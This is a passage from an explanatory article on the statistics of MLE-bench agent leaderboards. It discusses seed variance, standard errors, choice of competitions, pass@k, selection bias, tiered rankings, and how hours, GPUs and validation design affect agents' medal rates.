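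One approach is to convert each score with a formula, but the choice of formula can be arbitrary. *iML* (2026), a paper on another machine-learning agent, leaves scores such as accuracy and AUC unchanged and converts an error x into e^(−x), so that an error of 0 becomes a perfect 1. For taxi fares, an error of 3 dollars becomes 0.05. If the organisers had measured fares in cents, the same predictions would have an error of 300 and a converted score of practically zero.

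One bad result can also dominate an average of normalised scores. Suppose the score is 0 for a simple baseline and 1 for the gold threshold. One agent scores 0.9 in each of ten competitions. Another scores 1 in nine of them and −20 in the tenth, which is possible when the error metric has no upper limit. The first agent averages 0.9 and the second averages −1.1, despite nine golds. In a medal count, the second agent loses only one medal for the bad run. Developers can reduce the problem by setting a minimum score, but they must choose what that minimum is.

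Upgini re-ranks the agents by normalised score using the runs already submitted to OpenAI, so no agent can change places through better luck or hardware. But Upgini also keeps only the tabular competitions, so an agent might rise either because its medal rate understated how well it scored or because it is strong on tabular data. Isolating the effect of the measure would require comparing Upgini's ranking with the agents' medal rates on those competitions alone.

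Medal rates do not require a formula for comparing scores across competitions. The grading program compares each score with the medal thresholds for its own competition, whatever the metric. *Praxist* (2026), which covers another agent, takes its medals directly from that program. Kaggle also varies the thresholds with the number of entrants, to try to make a medal mean about the same thing in every competition.

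Percentile rank has the first two of these advantages, since it works with any metric and gives the worst possible run a score of 0. Other developers use similar measures. For example, *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports medals on MLE-bench's Low split and a rank-based score called HumanRank on MLE-Dojo, a separate benchmark.

The best argument for medals over percentile rank is that they put more weight on improvements near the top. Percentile rank gives a rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile five times as much credit as a rise from the 89th to the 99th. Yet Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves point out that gains get harder near the top, where the remaining opponents are more skilled. Someone who cares mainly about expert-level work may have good reason to count only the second rise. Medals can also separate the leaders more clearly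 than a graded score does, as Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*.

Developers can report gold rates and percentile ranks alongside medal rates. Anyone can calculate both for an existing entry from the submitted grading reports and the saved human leaderboards, without running the agent again. If one agent leads on all three measures, its lead does not depend on where Kaggle set the bronze threshold.

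## Seeds and the role of chance

Two equally good agents will usually get different medal rates by luck, so one will rank higher. An agent's first place therefore needs explaining only if the agent would probably come first again. Chance could explain most, but not all, of the gaps among the leaders on MLE-bench, and the published figures are detailed enough to tell which gaps it could explain.

### Why the same agent gets different results

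Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent is run repeatedly. They ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

The differences begin very early. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so one different token can change the rest of the run. In two attempts at the same problem in Django, a web framework, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. The researchers had set the model to always choose the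 most likely next token, but small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic were enough to change the choice.

Agents on MLE-bench also train models and divide up data, which adds further randomness. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a lucky division of the data can let a worse solution win the validation comparison. In their own results, an agent's rank in a single competition can vary widely between runs. One version of AIRA2 made three attempts at outlining organs in medical scans. After 24 hours its mean percentile rank was 26, with an interval from 5 to 68, which fits two runs near the 5th percentile and one near the 68th. In a competition on plant diseases, the same agent reached the 100th percentile all three times. Many of these differences cancel out over 75 competitions, so an agent's totals usually differ by only a few medals from pass to pass.

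### What three passes can show

OpenAI's table lists each medal rate with its standard error, and together these often reveal how many medals the agent won in each pass. Disarray's entry is 77.78 ± 0.44. A rate of 77.78% is 175 medals in 225 runs, and the only way to divide 175 medals among three passes that gives a standard error of 0.44 is 58, 58 and 59. The formula is:

SE = s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of passes, and s is the standard deviation of their medal counts, which measures how far the counts typically fall from their mean. Disarray's passes average 58.33 medals and differ from that mean by −0.33, −0.33 and +0.67. The squares of these differences add up to 0.67. Dividing by n − 1, which is 2, and taking the square root gives s = 0.58 medals. Dividing s by √3 gives 0.33 medals, or 0.44 percentage points.

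With many measurements, a range of about two standard errors either side of the mean makes a 95% interval. Three seeds need a much wider range because the standard deviation s is itself a rough estimate, which can easily be as low as a fifth of the true value or nearly twice as high. Three seeds can give similar scores by luck and make an erratic agent look steady. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on a field with the same problem, therefore multiplies the standard error by a number t that depends on the number of seeds. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three seeds, 2.26 with ten and 1.96 with very many. Disarray's 95% interval is 77.78 ± 1.9 points. OpenAI's table shows only one standard error either side, a range that with three seeds would include an agent's long-run medal rate only about 58% of the time.

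A standard error of zero is the clearest example of this problem. Disarray won medals in 20 of the 22 Low competitions in each of its three passes, so its entry for that split is 90.91 ± 0.00, but a fourth pass could have ended with medals in 19 or 21.

The meaning of "±" also varies, even within a paper. *ScienceFlow* gives the agent's medal rate in the Low split as 80.30 ± 1.52 in one place and 80.30 ± 2.62 in another. The 1.52 is a standard error and the 2.62 is a standard deviation, which is √3 times as large.

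To compare two agents, a reader can combine their standard errors:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The gap divided by this figure is called t. If both agents made three passes, t has to exceed at least 2.78 before the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold rises towards 4.30 if almost all the variation comes from one of the agents. These are the results for some of the gaps that decide who is first:

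| Comparison | Gap in points | SE of the gap | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoongFlow over MLEvolve | 1.33 | 1.54 | 0.9 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 over AIBuildAI | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.1 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 over MLEvolve | 3.11 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| ScienceFlow over MLEvolve with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Disarray over LoongFlow | 15.1 | 0.89 | 17.0 |

LoongFlow's lead over MLEvolve could easily be due to chance. LoongFlow won 46, 47 and 48 medals in its three passes. MLEvolve's figures are consistent with either 44, 47 and 47 medals or 45, 45 and 48. Either way, the two agents' medal counts overlap. LoongFlow's total also includes some padding for missing runs. Famou-Agent 2.0's lead over second place in the main table is no more convincing, and even its lead over fourth place falls short of the threshold.

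Disarray's lead over LoongFlow is far too large for this kind of chance to explain. Disarray's worst pass beat LoongFlow's best by ten medals. The t of 17 is imprecise because both standard errors come from only three passes. Even if each agent had a standard error of 3.64 points, the largest for any outside team in the early-2026 table, the gap would still be 2.9 standard errors. The lead may not come from Disarray's design, though, because its developers reported using feedback from the test set.

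ScienceFlow's lead over MLEvolve passes the test by a small margin. The threshold for this pair is about 3.0, and t is 3.5.

Developers could settle the smaller gaps by running more passes, but they would need a lot of them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs per agent are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 2-point improvement takes nine runs and a 1-point improvement takes 36. This formula reproduces their figures, with δ as the size of the improvement:

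n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ²

For LoongFlow and MLEvolve, s is about 1.89 points and the gap is 1.33, so each agent would need about 32 passes. An agent that uses the full 24 hours per competition needs 1,800 GPU hours per pass, or 57,600 for all 32. Developers are unlikely to pay for that much computing to defend a lead of one medal per pass.

A single pass gives no standard error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". That is about right for a small gap between agents, though too harsh for a large one. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in its single 24-hour pass, while ScienceFlow averaged 52.67 over three passes. If Pro² Agent varies as much as ScienceFlow does, the gap of 0.44 percentage points in medal rate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. *Praxist*, which also reports single passes over the 75 competitions, rightly describes its medal rates as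 outcomes of one pass with no estimate of variance, and declines to compare them with the public leaderboard.

Gold rates need even more care than medal rates because agents win fewer golds. In *MLE-World*, plain AIDE's gold rate was 11.8%, twice the 5.9% of the version called Fusion. AIDE won six golds and Fusion three, in 51 runs each, so one more gold would raise either rate by 2.0 points.

Bootstrapping does not make up for having few seeds. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results with replacement and measures how much the average varies between samples. With three seeds, about one sample in 27, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest result three times. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it stretches from the lowest result to the highest. There is a 25% chance that all three runs land on the same side of an agent's median result, in which case the interval misses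 the median. In experiments on reinforcement-learning algorithms, *Position* (2024) found that bootstrapped intervals often failed with few seeds, and recommended at least 100 seeds for each pairing of algorithm and task.

### Chance in the choice of competitions

Running an agent more times on each task reduces the variation between attempts, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls "prediction noise". It does not reduce "data noise", the paper's term for the variation from the choice of tasks. OpenAI could have chosen a different 75 competitions by the same rules, and each agent would have scored higher on some selections than on others.

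Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates them. Suppose an agent has probability xᵢ of winning a medal in competition i. After K passes over n competitions, the variance of its medal rate (the square of the standard error) is:

variance = (Var(x) + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ÷ K) ÷ n

The first term reflects how much the competitions differ in difficulty for this agent. The second reflects luck within each competition, and only this term shrinks as K grows. An agent that always wins a medal in the same 52 competitions and never in the other 23 would get the same total in every pass, so its standard error across passes would be zero. Its medal rate would still depend on which competitions OpenAI had picked.

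ScienceFlow comes close to this extreme. Its best pass won medals in 54 competitions, and the other two passes won none in any competition that the best pass had missed. Its standard error across passes is 1.18 points, but allowing for the choice of competitions raises it to about 5.2.

For one pass with medal-or-no-medal results, Miller's formula for the standard error simplifies to √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the medal rate and n is the number of competitions. On 75 competitions, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for a medal rate of 60%, 5.3 for 70% and 4.8 for 78%. Extra passes reduce the error more when an agent's results on each competition are less predictable. For example, if an agent's chance of a medal is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across competitions, the formula gives a standard error about a quarter smaller for three passes than for one.

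These figures assume that the competitions are independent, but some clearly are not. The benchmark has three competitions on identifying dried plants, two on converting written text into spoken words (one in English and one in Russian), and two on diseases of apple leaves. ScienceFlow won medals in all seven. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for the correlation between results within such groups. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, this adjustment tripled the standard error. The groups in MLE-bench have only two or three members, so the effect should be much smaller, but its 75 competitions still provide somewhat less information than 75 unrelated ones would.

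Comparisons between agents are more precise than the figures for single agents suggest, because all the agents face the same competitions. If OpenAI happened to choose easy ones, every agent benefits. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference between two agents on each task:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the agents' results, which is high if they tend to succeed and fail in the same competitions. If each agent's standard error is 5.3 points, the standard error of the gap is 7.5 points when r is 0, 5.3 when r is 0.5 and 3.4 when r is 0.8.

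The medal totals alone do not reveal r. Suppose agent A wins 53 medals in one pass and agent B wins 47, a gap of 8 points:

| | Agents that mostly win the same competitions | Agents with different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | 47 | 37 |
| Only A wins | 6 | 16 |
| Only B wins | 0 | 10 |
| SE of the gap | 3.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Gap ÷ SE | 2.6 | 1.2 |

In the first case, A won every competition on which the two agents differed, which is fairly good evidence that A is better. In the second, A won 16 of the 26 competitions on which they differed, which could easily happen by chance. Papers rarely make this comparison, though anyone could make it from the grading reports of entries on the official leaderboard. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's paired formula to methods that compare more than two models at once,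 which is necessary for a leaderboard.

A claim that Disarray would beat LoongFlow again on these 75 competitions only has to account for the variation between passes, but a claim that Disarray is better at Kaggle competitions of this sort also has to account for the choice of competitions. Disarray's lead passes both tests, but the second much less comfortably. On that test, the lead is about 2.1 standard errors with no allowance for pairing, and more if the two agents' results are positively correlated, as they very probably are.

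ScienceFlow would probably beat MLEvolve again on MLE-bench, but MLEvolve could well come out ahead on another 75 competitions. ScienceFlow leads by 4.9 points. When the choice of competitions is included as a source of chance, the standard error of that gap is about 7.6 points if the two agents' results are uncorrelated and 5.4 if their correlation is 0.5. The correlation would need to be about 0.9 for the gap to be significant.

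Miller's method treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population, but OpenAI chose its competitions by hand. The wider standard error therefore applies to similar competitions that OpenAI might have chosen, but not to other kinds of work. People who cite a ranking as evidence for an agent design nearly always mean their claim to extend beyond these 75 competitions, so they need the wider figure.

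### Different formulas in the same table

Some papers use a third calculation, which fits neither claim. They pool all the runs as if each were a separate competition. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report 24-hour medal rates on their 30 competitions of 72.2 ± 4.7 for AIRA2 and 78.9 ± 1.1 for CobraAgent. They label both ± values as standard errors, so AIRA2 looks about four times as variable as CobraAgent.

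The errors differ in size because they were calculated with different formulas. AIRA2's published error of 4.7 points matches a formula that pools all 90 of its runs, √(0.722 × 0.278 ÷ 90). CobraAgent's 71 medals are consistent with three passes that won 24, 24 and 23, and the standard error across those passes is 1.1 points. The pooled formula would have given CobraAgent ± 4.3 points. Most of the other outside agents in the table also have small errors, while every version of AIRA2 has a medal-rate error of about 5 points after 24 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues took the outside agents' results from published runs, which may explain why the table mixes the two methods.

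OpenAI's own figures have the same inconsistency. For o1-preview with AIDE, Chan and colleagues report a standard error of 1.1 points in the original paper, which is consistent with 1,200 pooled runs, but the leaderboard lists 0.61. For GPT-4o with OpenHands, the standard error is 1.4 in the paper and 0.44 on the leaderboard.

Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question, because they are not independent. Pooling overstates the random variation between passes because it includes fixed differences in difficulty between competitions. It also understates the uncertainty from the choice of competitions, because it counts three attempts at one competition as three competitions. The standard error of the medal rate for ScienceFlow's 158 medals could be reported as 1.2 points across passes, 3.0 from pooled runs, or about 5.2 with the choice of competitions included.

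Readers therefore cannot decide between AIRA2 and CobraAgent by checking whether the published ranges overlap. They would need a paired comparison on the 30 competitions. Most of the material for this comparison exists, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues publish AIRA2's percentile ranks for individual competitions and Dalpha submitted CobraAgent's grading reports with its proposal.

### Counting the best of several attempts

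A mean over three passes estimates how an agent will do in one attempt at each competition, whereas pass@k gives credit for the best of k attempts. Chan and colleagues estimate pass@k from n attempts at each competition, c of which won a medal:

pass@k = average over competitions of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed. Suppose an agent wins a medal in two of 16 attempts at a competition. With k = 1, the competition contributes 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%. With k = 8, the fraction is 3,003 ÷ 12,870, or 23.3%, so the same two medals contribute 76.7%.

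Eight attempts at each competition doubled o1-preview's score, from 16.9% with a single attempt to 34.1%. In the same experiments, GPT-4o reached 17.0% with six attempts at each competition, about the same as o1-preview's score with one. A table that listed both figures as medal rates would make the two agents look equal, although o1-preview was about twice as good.

pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the winning attempt. The grader can, because it has the hidden answers. A user with eight finished models has to choose one by its validation score and will sometimes choose badly. A high pass@k shows that an agent can find a medal-winning solution, which is useful to know, but it does not show that the agent will deliver one.

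Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting the share of tasks an agent solves in all k attempts alongside the share it solves in at least one. On SWE-bench Verified, one of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts but not others.

*ScienceFlow* reports both its agent's mean medal rate, 70.22%, and the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal in at least one of three runs, 72.0% (54 of 75). The paper rightly calls the higher figure descriptive and uses the mean as its headline result. The medal counts also imply that the agent won a medal in all three runs in 50 or 51 competitions, or about 67% to 68%. The any-of-three and all-of-three rates are therefore only about five points apart, so more attempts would probably gain little.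 The agent's medal results show almost none of the inconsistency that let o1-preview double its score.

### Why the leader's score is probably too high

Selection also affects the comparison between agents. Suppose ten agents are equally good and each has a standard error of 1.2 points. The luckiest will rank first. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 1.8 points. The leader will beat the second agent by an average of 0.54 standard errors, or 0.6 points, even though the two are equally good.

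The bias in the top score grows with the number of entries, from 0.56 standard errors for two equally good agents to 1.87 for twenty. It is smaller when the agents differ in ability, because the best one can then lead without much luck. This effect explains very little of Disarray's 15-point lead in early 2026, but it could produce a lead about as large as Famou-Agent 2.0's 1.3 points in the main table.

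Agents with fewer passes benefit most from chance. The standard error of a single pass is √3 times that of a mean of three, so single-pass entries are more likely to land at either extreme, and people notice the ones at the top. Orze's claim to first place in the Low split came from one pass over 22 competitions. Developers can unintentionally add to this upward bias by testing several versions of an agent and submitting the one that scores best on the benchmark. The leaderboard does not show how many versions they tried.

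Running the leader again and averaging only the new passes removes the bias, because luck in the old passes does not carry over. If a developer averages the new passes together with the old ones, some of the bias remains.

An ordinary significance test does not account for choosing which agents to compare after seeing their scores. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce about two "significant" differences on average. Comparing the leader with the other agents is especially likely to mislead, because the leader was chosen for its high score.

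### Tiers instead of ranks

Dong and colleagues developed a test that deals with this problem and applied it to several agent benchmarks. They group agents into tiers that the benchmark cannot distinguish within. Starting from the top of the ranking, they compare each agent with the leader of the current tier. If the agent is significantly worse, it starts a new tier.

To decide which gaps between agents are significant, they calculate a paired t across tasks for every pair of agents. They then shuffle the agents' names within each task, as if all the agents were equally good, and record the largest t among the pairs. Repeating this many times shows how large the biggest gap tends to be by chance, and an observed gap has to exceed that to count as significant. In simulations with ten equal agents, this method wrongly found differences among them 3% to 6% of the time. A standard correction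 that covered only the comparisons made on the way down the ranking did so 11% to 24% of the time.

They used the test on the top ten agents of three leaderboards: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer. The first two each had a single tier, so the test could not distinguish the tenth-place agent from the first. On OSWorld-Verified, seven agents had results for each task, and these formed two tiers. No two agents in adjacent places differed significantly on any of the three leaderboards.

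This is mostly because the top scores have moved closer together. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points, and the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4. The test needs a gap of about 6.3 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The top ten together had solved only 91% of the problems, so the agents had not run out of problems to solve.

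Grading errors made the order on SWE-bench Verified even less reliable. Stricter tests written by other researchers rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Correcting the scores reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had differed. But Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs, which suggests that almost any change of that size would have rearranged the order.

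There is good evidence that medal rates on MLE-bench can separate strong agents from weaker ones, even among the leaders. Dong and colleagues analysed released runs from 27 entrants on 74 of its competitions, and the top ten formed four tiers when ranked by medals. The leading agents' scores have also differed much more on MLE-bench than on SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's early-2026 MLE-bench table, the top ten spanned about 34 points.

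Graded scoring separated the top ten agents less well than medals did, which is surprising because it uses more information. Dong and colleagues gave each run 0 if it did no better than the median human submission, 1 if it reached gold, proportional credit in between, and up to 3 for results beyond gold. Under this scoring, the top ten formed three tiers instead of four. The difference was larger on their saturation index, which was 0.10 for medals and 0.73 for the graded score. The index is near 0 when the top five are clearly separated and near 1 when the gaps between them are within noise.

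They attribute this to the extreme values that some Kaggle metrics produce, since a few very high scores can add more noise than information. Only 10.8% of the runs beat the gold standard, so giving credit above it could also add little. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, nearly half the runs beat the human reference. Graded scoring separated the top ten there into three tiers, while pass-or-fail scoring put them all in one.

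This result weakens the argument that medals are too noisy to rank agents, but it does not show whether medals or percentile rank is the better measure. Dong and colleagues did not test percentile rank on MLE-bench, and it has no extreme values of this kind because it cannot go above 100.

Four tiers separate the agents much less finely than ten ranks would. Six of the nine pairs of neighbouring agents are in the same tier. The other three pairs are split by a tier boundary, but this does not show that the higher agent is better than the lower one, because the test compares agents only with the leader of a tier. If a tier holds the agents in second, third and fourth place, the agent in fifth is significantly worse than the one in second, but it may be indistinguishable from the one in fourth.

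## Unequal budgets

An agent that reliably beats another on the same competitions may simply have had more time or computing power. On MLE-bench, doubling an agent's time or giving it a second graphics processor (GPU) can add more medals than the difference between the first- and fourth-ranked agents. A lead of that size is weak evidence that the leading agent has a better design unless both agents had the same resources.

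### What an agent can spend

An agent's budget has at least five parts:

| Part | What more of it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Longer training and more attempts | 12 to 36 per competition on OpenAI's leaderboard |
| GPUs | Larger models, or several experiments at once | One A10 in OpenAI's default setup, eight H200s for AIRA2 |
| Tokens | More reading and writing by the base model | 127.5 million read and 15.0 million written in one pass by AIDE with o1-preview |
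| Money | More tokens and better machines | $9.6 for a 4-hour version of MARS, $60.5 for the 24-hour version |
| Candidate solutions | More to choose from at the end | At most 500 scripts for AIDE in OpenAI's main experiments |

The token counts come from Chan and colleagues, and the dollar costs from Chen and colleagues, the Google team behind MARS.

The number of candidates an agent can try depends heavily on the other parts of its budget. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can try about 1 to 20 solutions a day when the models are slow to train. With eight GPUs running separate experiments, an agent can try about eight times as many.

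*ScienceFlow* treats the budget as a list of separate limits, any of which can constrain an agent, including disk space. The ScienceFlow agent saves its work at many points so that it can return to an earlier state. *ScienceFlow* estimates that with only 32 GiB of storage per competition, saving just the changes would leave the medal rate at 70.22%, but saving a full copy each time would cut it to 59.11%.

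### Twelve hours or twenty-four

PiEvolve, an agent from Fractal AI Research, has two entries on the official leaderboard, one with 12 hours per competition and one with 24. The longer one has the same medal rate as MLEvolve, which took 12. These are the medals behind the published rates, including PiEvolve's padding for missing runs:

| Split | Runs | PiEvolve, 12 hours | PiEvolve, 24 hours | MLEvolve, 12 hours |
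|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 66 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| Medium | 114 | 52 | 67 | 66 |
| High | 45 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| All | 225 | 117 (52.0%) | 138 (61.33%) | 138 (61.33%) |

PiEvolve ties with MLEvolve only when it runs for twice as long. With 12 hours each, MLEvolve leads by 21 medals, or 9.3 percentage points. This gap is about six standard errors, far more than chance variation between passes would explain. With the extra time, PiEvolve won 21 more medals, 15 of them in the Medium split.

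The 12-hour comparison still does not prove that MLEvolve has the better design. Both agents rely mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, but PiEvolve also uses GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in some modules. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list both as using one GPU, but agents on the leaderboard have used GPUs of very different speeds. Still, the comparison shows that one agent was nine points behind at the halfway mark, which is not visible from their tie for third place.

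### From one GPU to eight

In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o on three kinds of machine. It won medals in 9.1% of runs with no GPU, 8.7% with one A10 and 10.2% with two. The last figure has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the extra GPUs brought no clear gain. The researchers read some of the logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

The same agent's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and a limit of 5,000 scripts instead of 500. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added the rest slowly. Agents at that time ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk space, which ended some runs early, and they rarely considered how long their code would take.

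A better setup could still help an old agent a lot. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran AIDE with o1-preview in AIRA-dojo, their own software environment for such agents. The agent won medals in 45.9% of runs in the Low split, compared with 35.2% in OpenAI's results with the same scaffold and base model. The researchers credit their environment, but they also used an H200, a much more powerful GPU than OpenAI's A10, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the environment from that of the GPU.

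Newer agents make much better use of hardware. MARS won medals in 56.0% of runs with one A100 and 12 virtual processors. A version called MARS+ reached 62.7%, or 15 more medals in 225 runs, with two faster H100s, 48 virtual processors and two searches running at once. MARS+ briefly led the official table, but with MARS's 56.0% it would have ranked behind MLEvolve, PiEvolve, ML-Master 2.0 and an earlier entry for Famou-Agent 2.0.

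The most detailed evidence comes from AIRA2, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta designed to use many GPUs at once. It has a shared collection of candidate solutions and up to eight workers, each with its own H200. Each worker is a language-model agent that writes code, runs it and reads the output until it has a new solution for the collection. When a worker is free, a central program sends it a solution from the collection to improve or, in 15% of cases, two to combine, so no worker has to wait for another to finish. The program picks a solution ranked r out of n with a probability proportional to (n − r + 1)⁵, so with ten solutions the best has a 45% chance and the second-best 27%.

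The researchers tested AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 of the 75 competitions, three times each. Here are its medal rates, with mean percentile ranks in brackets:

| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% (41.3) | 41.1% (56.8) | 51.1% (63.5) |
| 4 | 37.8% (56.9) | 55.6% (71.2) | 62.2% (76.5) |
| 8 | 38.9% (59.9) | 57.8% (71.8) | 61.1% (76.0) |

The same basic design with the same base model can therefore have a medal rate from 22% to 62%. In 90 runs, agents won 15 more medals after 24 hours with eight GPUs than with one, but only two more than with four. After 72 hours, they won one fewer with eight GPUs than with four.

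The extra GPUs helped much more when the workers could build on each other's results. In another version, eight workers started from scratch every time and the program submitted the best solution that any of them found. Its score improved quickly and then levelled off. After 72 hours its mean percentile rank was 65.2, only 1.7 points above the 63.5 for a single GPU with the shared collection. The full design with eight GPUs scored 12.5 points above that single GPU. It makes little sense to divide AIRA2's score into a part due to hardware and a part due to design, because the effect of each depends on the other.

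AIRA2 looks less impressive given its rivals' budgets. On the same 30 competitions, MLEvolve won medals in 57.8% of runs with one GPU, the same rate as AIRA2 with eight. Both used Gemini 3 Pro. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list MLEvolve's result with the 24-hour results, but the official leaderboard gives its running time as 12 hours. If the leaderboard is right, MLEvolve used 12 GPU-hours per run and AIRA2 used 192, 16 times as many.

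With its extra hardware, AIRA2 won gold in 32.2% of runs, compared with 22.2% for MLEvolve, and its mean percentile rank was 71.8, compared with 64.1. With only one GPU, it was behind MLEvolve on medals, golds and percentile rank. Its developers acknowledge that it may not be the best choice for short runs or a single GPU. They also held back 20% of its training data to judge its solutions, which probably reduced the number of medals it won.

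The same adjustment matters when comparing AIRA2 with CobraAgent, which it beat on percentile rank after 24 hours. CobraAgent used one GPU, so its budget was 24 GPU-hours per run. The stronger version of AIRA2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, had used 24 GPU-hours after three hours. At that point, its percentile rank was 71.7, compared with 72.7 for CobraAgent, and it had 22 fewer medals in total, although it had more golds. According to a caption in the AIRA2 paper, the agent surpasses the strongest baselines at 24 GPU-hours, but the paper's table does not support this for percentile rank or total medals.

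### A formula for hours and GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts AIRA2's mean percentile rank P from the number of GPUs, N, and the hours, t:

P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1)

g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

For Gemini 3.0 Pro, α is 0.973, γ is 2.631 and β is 4.854. These values fit only with base-10 logarithms. The formula can be used to compare two ways of spending 24 GPU-hours:

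| | One GPU for 24 hours | Eight GPUs for 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| log(γt + 1) | log 64.1 = 1.807 | log 8.89 = 0.949 |
| log(βN + 1) | log 5.85 = 0.767 | log 39.8 = 1.600 |
| g | 1.349 | 1.478 |
| Predicted percentile rank | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| Observed percentile rank | 56.8 | 59.9 |

Both predictions are within a point of the result. Because hours and GPUs each enter the formula through a logarithm, every further hour or GPU adds less than the one before. For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, the best number of GPUs under the formula is √(γC ÷ β). With 24 GPU-hours this is 3.6, so the best plan would be four GPUs for six hours, with a predicted percentile rank of 61.0. If the budget doubles, the best plan uses about 1.4 times as many GPUs, each running about 1.4 times as long.

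The formula summarizes one agent well, but it assumes that performance approaches 100 as resources grow, which is not true of every competition. In a competition on detecting toxic comments without bias against particular groups, the eight-GPU agent was at the 8th percentile after three hours and still there after 72. In another, on rating photographs of shelter pets, it rose from the 54th percentile to the 89th.

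AIRA2's formula is also less reliable with a new base model. The researchers kept β, refitted the other two constants on runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro with one and two GPUs, and predicted the results for eight. The typical error was 3.6 percentile points, but it was much larger early on. After three hours with eight GPUs, the agent reached 71.7, while the refitted formula gives 62.4. The effect of a bigger budget on one agent is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and applying AIRA2's formula to every agent would not fairly correct a leaderboard for unequal budgets.

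### Why more search can lower the score

A longer run can leave an agent with a worse submission. Toledo and colleagues ran three agents for 90 hours on the Low split, with ten runs per competition. AIDE stopped improving. An agent that used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes explores less promising solutions, improved for about 50 hours and then got worse. An agent that always worked on its best solution so far reached a medal rate of about 53%, six points above the best 24-hour result, before it declined too. Meanwhile, their validation scores kept rising.

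The explanation lies in how the agent chooses its final answer. The candidate with the best validation score, like the top agent on a leaderboard, usually owes part of its lead to luck, and this part grows with the number of candidates. Such luck slows progress but should not reverse it, because a higher validation score still points to a better solution on average if the random errors are about the same size for every candidate. The submission can get worse only if some candidates have badly misleading scores.

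Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. An agent's script mixed up text labels and numbers when it calculated its validation error, and the scoring function returned a perfect 0.0 whatever the predictions were. No other solution can beat a perfect score, so the agent would keep the faulty one for the rest of the run. If one candidate in 100 had a bug like this, an agent that tried 20 candidates would have an 18% chance of producing at least one faulty candidate, and an agent that tried 200 would have an 87% chance.

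Toledo and colleagues measured how often agents miss a medal because they find a good enough solution but submit a different one. They let the agents search as usual but picked the final solution by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. For two of the four agents, the gain was as large as when the test score was used throughout the search.

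The researchers also took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test. That added about 10 points, but like pass@k, this method gives the agent extra chances.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues built AIRA2 to test whether a more reliable validation score would stop the decline. Their method, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, divides the labelled data once, before the search starts, and in the same way for every run. The agent trains on 80%. A separate program uses another 10% to score each candidate during the search, and the last 10% to choose the final submission. The agent never sees the labels in either of these smaller sets and cannot calculate its own score.

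They compared it with the older arrangement, in which the agent splits the data and reports its own scores:

| Mean percentile rank with eight GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports its own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Between 24 and 72 hours, each run used another 384 GPU-hours. They gained 4.2 percentile points with the hidden evaluation and nothing without it.

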